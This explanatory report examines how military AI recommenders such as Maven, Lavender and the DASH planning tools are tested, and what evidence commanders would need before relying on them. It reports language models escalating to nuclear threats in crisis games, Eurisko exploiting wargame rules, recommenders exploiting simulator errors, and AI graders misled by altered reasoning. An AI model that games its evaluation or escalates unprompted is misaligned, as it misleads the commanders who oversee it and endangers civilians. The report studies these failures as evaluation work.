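# Validating military AI recommenders: the evidence commanders would need before relying on them more widely

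## AI systems that advise commanders, and how they are tested

An AI recommender is an AI system that proposes a military decision, such as a target, a weapon or a plan, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used advisory software since the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe the early versions in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) as intricate decision trees to which programmers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers increasingly train such systems on data instead. Engineers can't read through a trained network to find a faulty branch, as they could with a decision tree, so an armed force has to test the network to learn whether its advice is good.

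Recommenders fall between autonomous weapons and systems that only display data. Wood and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. A recommender proposes an action to a person, and nothing happens until the person agrees. A map that shows four hundred vehicles, each where a radar last detected it, is a display. Once the software marks twelve of them as probable missile launchers and sorts the twelve by urgency, it is recommending, regardless of what the vendor calls it. The line between recommenders and autonomous weapons can also blur, because it depends on a person really deciding. An officer who approves every item on a list within seconds is operating something close to an autonomous weapon.

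### The main kinds of recommender

Target nomination is the most disputed use of these systems. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces use. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person in its database, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details should be treated with some caution. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any destructive action based on Gospel's output.

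A weapon-to-target matching program takes a list of targets and a list of available units, and proposes which unit should fire which weapon at which target. Range, flight time, ammunition stocks and the danger to people nearby limit the choice. Armies want help with this because targets move. Park, Shim and Kim, South Korean defence researchers, note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that commanders must find a free artillery unit quickly. The US Army tried out a matching program called FIRESTORM in its Project Convergence exercise in Arizona in 2020.

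Other recommenders draft courses of action, which are plans for carrying out a military task that state which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Park and colleagues divide the work into mission analysis, the development of several options, analysis of those options by wargame or simulation, and the commander's choice. Much of this work depends on an estimate of what the enemy will probably do. Some planning software follows written doctrine, so staff can trace why it produced a given plan. Software that learns a direct mapping from data to plans copes better with volume and speed but is much harder to explain. The newest tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft options in ordinary prose. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced one such effort, Thunderforge, to bring AI-assisted planning and wargaming to the US commands for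 the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Park and colleagues present a design for a planning system and remark that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce.

The newest systems are agents that monitor data feeds. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025) announced Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project, which uses technology from the software company Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. It also promises rigorous testing and operational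 evaluation but does not describe the tests. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

Agents that watch data feeds pose a different testing problem from planning tools. Staff can judge a planning tool by its answers to their questions. A feed-watching agent works without being asked, so its worst failure may be an event it never reported. Testers therefore have to count omissions as well as bad options.

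### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines several of these functions. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a much narrower effort to help intelligence analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The project's engineers thought that computer-vision models could scan the footage and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. The models worked, but analysts were still switching between eight disconnected screens, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record*. The team therefore built a shared workspace around the models, and this workspace grew into a command system. By September 2026, it had replaced "six, eight,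 ten" older systems for analysing data, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps moved in October to widen access across the whole service. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that, during the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets, roughly 1,000 of them in the first day.

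Stanley told Congress that the Iran campaign had settled whether AI-enabled warfare works, and that the remaining task was to extend it to more than three million people in the department. His statement gives figures for speed, strikes, data consumption and user numbers, but not for how often the recommendations were right. A commander deciding how far to rely on a system that shortens targeting from weeks to hours would want to know whether the error rate rises, falls or stays the same.

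### From sensor to decision

This hypothetical but ordinary case shows where errors can enter. A drone films a truck beside a warehouse, and forty minutes later a commander is looking at a proposal to destroy the truck with a guided rocket. Roughly the following happens in between.

1. Sensors collect data. They cover some places better than others, and the enemy hides real launchers and sets out decoys. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts both sensor availability and deception among the causes of skewed data.
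2. A vision model labels the object. If the developers trained it on desert footage and this truck is standing in snow, the model may return "rocket launcher" with high confidence. A difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now meets goes by the name of distribution shift.
3. Software joins the label to other reports, perhaps an intercepted call or yesterday's satellite image. It can merge two trucks into one, or attach a stale report to a fresh sighting. Wood and colleagues add the case of a local expression, harmless to anyone from the region, that a speech system flags as suspect.
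4. A model estimates what the truck is for and what the enemy will do next. CSET separates predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a rocket will land, from predictions about people, for which accurate models do not exist. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate of the enemy's intentions can spoil the whole plan that follows.
5. The recommender ranks the truck against other targets and proposes a weapon. It optimises whatever objective its designers wrote down. If they left out the clinic across the road, or the chance that the brigade will need those rockets tomorrow, the ranking leaves them out as well.
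6. A language model writes the summary for the commander. It may drop the doubt attached to the original label. CSET warns that such models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications.
7. The commander decides. People under time pressure are prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the user could have known it. They also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is right.

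The truck may also have driven off by then.

Small error rates add up along such a chain, so testing only the vision model, one of the seven steps, does not show how often the whole chain goes wrong. If each of the first six steps independently goes right 95 times in 100, all six go right with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, and roughly one proposal in four reaches the commander with a flaw. These numbers are only an illustration, and real steps are not independent. A good decoy may fool the drone and the satellite together, while an alert analyst can correct a bad label before it does any damage.

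### Model, agent and deployed system

"The AI" is therefore a poor name for what is being tested, because it could mean a model, an agent or the whole deployed system. A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs, such as Claude or the network that labels trucks. An agent is a model together with software that lets it work through several steps, query databases and use other programs without a new instruction each time. The deployed system includes the models and agents, the data feeds, the screens, the procedures, and the staff who read the output and act on it.

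Good results at one level do not carry over to the next. A language model may answer exam questions about artillery very well, but an agent built on it may give bad advice because its database query returned last week's ammunition figures. A good agent can do harm in a headquarters where one tired officer reviews two hundred options in a shift. Conversely, a mediocre vision model may be safe to use if analysts have time to look at every image themselves.

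The parts also change at different speeds. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors it allows on its most classified networks from one to eight. The Pentagon's strategy also requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. A command system could therefore keep its name and interface while the model inside it changes several times a year, and some earlier test results would stop applying with each change.

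### The vocabulary of testing

Testing means running a system under known conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation is the judgement of what those records mean for a decision, such as whether to field the system. Verification checks whether the engineers built what the specification asked for, and validation checks whether the result does the job that its users need done. Imagine a matching program whose specification tells it to pick the cheapest munition in range. It could pass verification perfectly and fail validation, because the commander needed the munition that would spare the house next door. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean something else: data for tuning a model during development.)

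Armed forces also divide testing by who does it and when. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, and aims to find faults and measure progress against the specification. In operational testing, military users carry out realistic missions with the system, and testers independent of the developer judge whether it is effective and suitable in those users' hands. In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing for major programmes. The office's staff shrank significantly after a 2025 memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, according to the GAO, Congress's watchdog.

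AI strains this division of labour. In a guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense (2025) observes that AI-enabled systems change configuration so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from any one test. It therefore recommends involving testers from the start of development and keeping them involved.

Discussions of military AI also often conflate reliability, trust and reliance. Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly under stated conditions. Trust is the user's attitude toward the system. Reliance is what the user does with its advice, which may be to follow it, check it or ignore it. A captain with ninety seconds to decide may rely on a system she does not trust. Kane and Chaudhry describe the reverse danger, in which operators bypass a tool because nobody has established how it fails. The goal is calibrated reliance, meaning that people rely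 on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. A survey in which officers report high trust in a recommender is not evidence that they should follow it.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. Its most concrete provisions concern data. Developers train a model on a training set and tune it with a validation set. Developers and testers then share a test set, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The manual also requires an independent test set that shares no items with the others and that developers never receive. Developers who had this set could, even unintentionally, build a model that performs well on its items and little else.

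The independent test set must represent real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must also contain out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training data, to show whether the system still performs well when conditions change. The set should grow over time. In the example of the truck beside the warehouse, testers would try the vision model on snow, smoke and unfamiliar vehicles as well as on more desert footage.

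The Department of Defense manual places attacks on AI systems under live fire testing, which assesses a system's lethality and how well it survives enemy action. It requires testers to include data poisoning (tampering with a model's training or test data), evasion (deceiving the system into a wrong result), and attempts to extract information by querying the system.

Testers are to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope (the stated set of tasks and conditions for which it is approved), and what happens when the system leaves that envelope. They are also to assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, and how confident users are in the system. Users' confidence is a measure of trust and gives a commander little information by itself.

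Each programme needs a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and must set criteria that will trigger new testing. Testers must make it possible to detect data drift, a change over time in the data that the system receives, promptly. They must also support safeguards such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and reverting to an earlier version when the system performs badly.

Manual 5000.101 is detailed, but it sets no minimum share of correct recommendations and no minimum number of test cases. Test agencies must define what counts as adequate testing for each system, and each programme sets its own performance requirements. This is defensible, since a tool that suggests truck routes should not face the same threshold as one that nominates people for attack. But a commander who knows only that a system was "tested under Manual 5000.101" knows rather little about its performance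 without the criteria and the results.

The manual's narrow scope is a more serious limit. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, and it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward, often in simulation, and is one way to build a program that plans or fights. Generative AI includes the large language models that now rank targets, draft plans and drive agents. The department promised to update the manual once test procedures for these techniques had matured. Although the manual excludes generative models, it oddly instructs testers to account for hallucinations, the invented output typical of those models.

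Because of this exclusion, the rules suit only part of a system like Maven. The manual is written for AI such as the vision models that find vehicles in drone footage, but not for a language model that prioritises the resulting targets. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that the parent instruction covers all systems the department acquires through its normal acquisition process, and some others, so such a model is not wholly exempt from operational testing. But the rules include no version of the AI-specific procedures (for withheld data, unfamiliar cases and attacks) adapted to software that writes a different answer each time. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, which presumably include much of the detail in the manual.

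The gap remained in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still gave 9 December 2024 as the date of Manual 5000.101 and recorded no change to it. The list was recent enough to include a new cyber-testing manual from February 2026. The Pentagon had announced Agent Network in January. A programme office that wanted to field a language-model recommender in July had a general duty to test it but no operational-test manual written for that kind of AI.

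## What counts as a correct recommendation

Manual 5000.101 leaves each programme to set its own performance requirements, and a programme can't do that until it has decided what makes a recommendation correct. This is fairly easy for a vision model, because somebody can usually find out whether the truck it identified as a rocket launcher was one, but there is no equivalent fact to check a plan against. If a vendor reports that a planning tool was right 90% of the time, the buyer can learn little from the figure without knowing what standard the plans were judged by.

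Testers can judge whether a recommendation is correct in four ways. They can check that the plan breaks no stated constraint, ask experts whether it is sound, run it in a simulation, or see whether it works in reality.

### One plan, four verdicts

Suppose a recommender proposes that a battalion cross a river at a northern ford at two in the morning, while artillery fires on the far bank, and hold the far side by dawn. The four standards could give these verdicts:

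| Standard of correctness | How testers apply it | Verdict on the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated constraints | Software checks ranges, fuel, ammunition and timings | Pass: every unit can do its part in the time given |
| Expert judgement | Five experienced planners read the plan | Fail, by four votes to one: there is one route and no reserve |
| Simulation | A computer plays the plan 100 times | Pass: the battalion takes the far bank in 83 runs |
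| Real outcome | The battalion carries out the plan | Pass: the enemy had withdrawn the evening before |

The constraint check takes little effort and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the constraints somebody thought to write down. A plan that passes is at best viable, meaning the force could execute it with the units, weapons and time given. The share of viable plans is one of the main results reported from the US Air Force's DASH experiments. The planners saw that a single blocked ford would strand half the battalion. The simulation's designers had assumed a firm riverbed and defenders who stay put, so none of the 100 runs could reveal that danger. The real crossing succeeded because of a withdrawal that nobody on the attacking side knew about.

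A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a commander could try two plans once each, one with an 80% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance. The worse plan would succeed while the better one failed in 10% of such trials (0.5 × 0.2). In another 50%, both plans would succeed or both would fail. A tester who graded by results alone would therefore rank the plans correctly only 40% of the time.

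In a real war the commander tries only one plan, so nobody sees what another would have achieved. If the commander rejects a proposed target, testers may never learn whether it was a launcher. They still need real outcomes, because these can expose mistakes that the rules, the experts and the simulation all share. But they need many of them, along with a record of what the commander knew at the time.

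*The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts military planning with software, where a test can put a price on each solved problem. Military success has too many dimensions for that. CSIS would rather test military AI systems as armies test junior staff officers, on whether they grasp the commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. This seems sensible, although superiors watch an officer for years, while the Pentagon may replace a model after a few months. Few such tests exist. CSIS found that only about 2% of the AI benchmarking studies it counted dealt with defence, and most of those concerned cyberattacks and biosecurity.

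### The law of war as a separate requirement

A plan could meet all four standards and still be illegal. Shelling a village until the defenders leave might satisfy every constraint in the software, seem tactically sound to planners, win in simulation and succeed in the field. Testers should therefore require every recommendation to comply with the law of war. If they averaged compliance with speed and ammunition saved, a high score for speed could offset an unlawful strike.

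Two legal principles matter most here. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that distinction and proportionality need different tests. For distinction, testers can run a system on thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive, and count the mistakes. Proportionality can't be reduced to an accuracy score, so Callahan would give the system simulated problems, such as a command post close to a school. Testers would check whether it suggests a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, and whether it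 advises against striking when the harm would be excessive.

Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds benchmarks of this kind and has an interest in their use. The proposal also leaves open the hardest step, which is deciding when harm is excessive. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so testers would need a panel of commanders and military lawyers, who would sometimes disagree. Testers couldn't rely on outcomes either, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, and a strike that happens to hurt no civilians may still have been unlawful.

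### How far experts agree

In a well-run panel, several experienced officers rate each plan against written criteria, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. They rate separately, because in a discussion the others tend to defer to the senior officer. The tester must then measure how much the officers agree before using their ratings to grade a machine.

Raw agreement flatters a panel. Suppose two officers rate 100 plans, each calls 80 of them viable, and they give the same verdict on 80. That looks solid. But two officers who handed out their approvals at random would both approve 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the plans and both reject 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. They would agree on 68% without reading a page. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

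kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.38 comes from 70 plans that both officers approve, 10 that both reject and 20 on which they split. Of the 20 plans that one officer rejects, the other rejects only half. This matters because catching bad plans is the main purpose of the exercise.

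The same 80% raw agreement can also come with a higher kappa. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to language models. In a side check, two experts independently read 40 answers in which a model had proposed an action of its own, and judged which listed option each proposal was closest to. Both experts matched the proposal to the model's usual answer in 20 cases, neither did in 12, and only one did in 8. They therefore agreed in 80% of cases, but because their verdicts were more evenly divided between matches and non-matches, chance agreement is only about 50% and kappa is roughly 0.6.

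Chance-corrected statistics become erratic when nearly every item gets the same verdict. On the benchmark's questions about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, the model DeepSeek gave the same answer in all five runs on almost every question, yet its Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was about zero. Testers should publish the table of ratings along with the coefficient.

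The remedy for a low kappa depends on its cause. If the criteria were vague, the testers can rewrite them and repeat the rating. If the officers understand a plan the same way but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, more rating won't produce a right answer, and a majority vote only hides the disagreement. A high kappa doesn't prove that the panel is right either, since officers who went through the same staff college can make the same mistake.

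### Simulations as judges

A simulation can run a plan thousands of times, which is impossible with a panel or a real war. The results are only as reliable as the simulation's models of physics and enemy behaviour. Engineers can use a test range to find many errors in the physics, such as simulated radios that never fail or mud that never slows a truck, but they have no comparable check on enemy behaviour. If the simulated defenders always follow published doctrine, a plan can win every run by exploiting a habit that real defenders would quickly abandon.

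Brewer and Blair raised this worry in 1979, warning that computer-simulated crises may mislead policymakers because computers can't capture the complexity of real ones (cited in Shrivastava et al., 2024, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*). AI's victories in commercial games offer limited reassurance because, as *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) points out, realistic wargames have more possible starting positions and more choices at each step.

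The problem gets worse when developers tune a recommender on the same simulator that will be used to test it. Suppose the simulator's estimate of a plan's chance of success is typically off by ten percentage points, sometimes high and sometimes low. A system generates 1,000 plans, each with a true chance of 50%, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that estimate will be around 82%. The system has picked the plan the simulator overrates most. Training repeats this selection many times, so it can find errors the simulator's builders never knew about.

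In an early example from 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet for a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller, and won with a mass of slow, heavily armoured ships that experienced players thought absurd. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko's fleet won again the next year. One of its tactics was to destroy its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the rest, since the rules set no penalty for losing their crews.

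Testers can hold back a second simulator, just as they hold back a set of test data under Manual 5000.101. A different team should build it, and the developers should never train the recommender on it. If a plan wins in one simulator and loses badly in the other, testers should examine it closely. Even a plan that wins in both may be a poor one, because the two teams may have made the same wrong assumption about the enemy.

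In some newer wargames, a language model also acts as referee. Matlin (2026) objects in *Position* that the model's text then determines both what each side attempts and what happens. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable case for its safety, and for now would use these games only to stress-test language models that might influence decisions.

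### Language models in crisis games

Most of the published experiments are stress tests of this sort. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 described the consequences. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

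All five models escalated at the start. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without any conflict, while GPT-4 took no violent action there. The scores depend on the researchers' weights, which count one nuclear action the same as five non-violent escalations. The experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better.

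*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with language models in the same game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, played a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated such teams. The game was designed so that no choice, including doing nothing, was best.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did. GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so by this count the oldest model behaved most like the experts. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels and to let an AI weapon run fully automatically. Because the count gives all 21 actions equal weight, it doesn't show whether a model differs from the experts on the few that could start a war. The models' choices also did not change significantly when the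 researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

Those models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another and copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises, again with no human players. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

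Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. No model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models, but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

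Payne's game had winners, so it illustrates the problem with using simulation as the standard for a correct recommendation. Judged by victories, Claude was the best strategist in the open-ended games, but it won them by steadily escalating to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Developers who tuned a recommender to win this game would probably get one that makes such threats.

The rules of a game can matter as much as the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players found ways out, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Once that side had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms, it came to nuclear war. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say that they can't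 tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. (They credit Payne with finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's main results, that is the figure for nuclear signalling by both sides.)

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is much larger, with 151 scenarios, eight models and about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and recommended actually using them in under 2%. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate.

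The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, with only the order of the options changed, it gave the same answer every time in just 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But consistency doesn't prove that the advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use the most often.

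Tests can find serious faults even where experts don't agree on an answer. If a system recommends threatening nuclear war, the commander should know whether asking again would have produced the opposite advice. Testers can also decide in advance which changes should alter the advice, such as the arrival of an enemy brigade, and which should not, such as reordering the options. These tests don't produce a percentage of correct answers, and a vendor who quotes one for decisions of this kind has scored the system against somebody's opinion.

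### Agreement with a chosen decision-maker

In the Moment, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2022, makes that choice openly. It deals with decisions on which qualified people disagree, beginning with battlefield triage, where a medic short of time and supplies must choose whom to treat first. Researchers put scenarios to human decision-makers and use the answers to measure attributes such as risk aversion or adherence to protocol. They then adjust an algorithm to match a chosen person or group, and score how closely its decisions match the target's. The programme also studies whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm whose attributes resemble their own.

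Scoring a system by its agreement with a particular person has an advantage over using a majority vote, since a commander can know whose judgement the system imitates. But an algorithm that perfectly matches a reckless medic gets a perfect score, even though it copies the medic's factual mistakes along with the medic's priorities. People may also be more willing to delegate to a system merely because it shares their prejudices.

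Alignment scores are most useful when the facts are settled and only priorities are in dispute. Whether a tourniquet will stop the bleeding is a medical question, so testers should check the algorithm's answer against medical evidence before they assess whose judgment it resembles.

### Judging the path as well as the result

An agent may take dozens of steps before it recommends anything, and a bad process can still produce a good recommendation. Suppose an agent checks last month's list of protected sites and proposes a lawful strike, and the list happens not to have changed since. A tester who looks only at the proposal will mark it correct, but the same agent may later propose striking a hospital that was added to the list after its copy was made. Some steps also have effects of their own, as when an agent diverts a drone or reserves ammunition.

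Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that testers must judge the whole sequence of steps an agent takes. In one of their scenarios, an agent reorders a commander's priorities, and the new list looks the same whether the agent took account of new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. In another, separate agents plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid alone, but the plans are based on different locations for the forces, and the fault appears only when the system combines them.

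Testers can write some requirements as rules about the log of an agent's actions. For example, a rule could require the agent to consult the current list of protected sites before it proposes any strike. Such a rule works even if the agent words its plan differently each time. The rules should require only what all acceptable sequences of actions have in common, because a test that requires one exact sequence will fail sound plans that were reached another way.

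Some steps call for judgement, and reading thousands of logs takes a lot of work, so developers often ask another language model to grade them. Richard and colleagues collect several reasons for caution. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with expert ratings of agents' work, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning altered the verdicts. In another study, changes to an agent's written reasoning raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%, although the agent's actions stayed the same. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to explore and to sort cases for human attention, but not to certify a system. Even for sorting, testers should have officers grade a sample of the same logs and calculate kappa between the judge's grades and the officers'.

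## Why a good average does not justify trust

Once testers have settled on a standard of correctness, they can count how many recommendations meet it and report a percentage. It is then tempting to argue that the system scored well on average, so commanders may rely on it. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The test cases resemble the cases that the system will meet in use.
2. All errors cost about the same.
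3. Errors are independent, so one wrong answer doesn't make others more likely.
4. The system in use is the one that the testers tested.
5. People catch the errors that remain.

All five assumptions might be close enough to true for a program that suggests truck routes on familiar roads, but most are doubtful for one that recommends targets or courses of action. The best public test case for them is a series of US Air Force experiments in which AI tools competed with human planners.

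### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025, each on one step of battle planning, under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software for matching weapons to targets. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, Henley reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

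Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, was more guarded. He told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in 16 minutes and the tools ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the machine plans weren't completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* adds the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for a cloudy day. The tools could still be "on par with human performance", since people make mistakes too, but that description includes no error rate for people or machines. Henley's only figure is for a single tool, whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. One change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than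 90%.

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, human planners and AI tools produced full courses of action for problems that combined air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The tools took less than a minute, while the planners took about 19 minutes.

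Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, qualified these numbers in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% is for the best of the tools that six companies brought. The human planners' experience was mostly in air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, with an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners' usual networks and data are classified, so they worked with unclassified approximations. Everyone received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the winning company tidied the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use.

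Ohlund also pointed out that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Small error rates add up here too. If each step were done correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 67% of plans would have no flaw. Ohlund judged none of the tools ready for operational use.

A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, began to address the problem of single steps by chaining three together: identifying what could be done about a target, matching weapons to it and generating courses of action. Different companies supplied the tools for each step. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing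 and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither account gives a viability figure, which would be more useful than the speed figures because MASH is the only experiment in the series that could show how errors pass from one tool to the next.

### How much of a score could be luck

The Air Force's account of DASH-3 doesn't give the number of plans behind the 97%. If it was 97 out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that the result doesn't rule out, runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. That is a range from one failure in 12 plans to one in 160. If the graders saw only 33 plans and passed 32, which also rounds to 97%, the lower end drops to 84%.

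Picking the best tool after seeing the results inflates its score, just as picking the plan that scores highest in a simulator does. Suppose six tools each have a true success rate of 90%, and graders score 30 plans from each. The top tool will score about 96% on average. The DASH tools presumably differed in quality, so luck need not explain the winner's whole lead. But an armed force that wants to know how good the winner is should test it again on new problems and use only the second score.

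Chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48% unless the samples were tiny. The more serious doubts are about the test conditions.

### Test cases and future use

An average depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system. Take a recommender that is right on 99% of routine cases and 40% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the test, its average is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.96

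If they make up 40% of what the system meets in use, its average becomes

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.75

A recommender's average performance can fall in wartime even if the software hasn't changed, because the conditions it handles badly may become more frequent. Smoke, jamming, missing reports and fighting in cities may be rare in a peacetime exercise but common by the second week of a war. An enemy who notices the weakness will try to create those conditions more often.

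Reporting the success rates for common and rare cases separately lets a commander who expects a different mix calculate a new average, but each rate needs enough test cases to be reliable. If 5% of cases are rare, a test of 100 includes only five of them. If the system gets two of those right, the 95% interval for its success rate on rare cases runs from about 5% to 85%. The overall score looks precise, but the test provides almost no information about performance in the conditions that matter most.

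There is some evidence that AI recommenders do worse in hard conditions than in easy ones. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested nine language models on a set of 136 military scenarios, reports that all nine made their best decisions in open country or desert and considerably worse ones in cities. When one side was hugely outmatched, the models often recommended either withdrawing too early or launching an attack that could not work.

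A test can miss a known weakness, such as the tools' handling of weather. The errors General Claude described after DASH-2 involved weather, but the DASH simulation could not fully represent it. In DASH-3, people therefore manually announced effects such as a closed airfield, and Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

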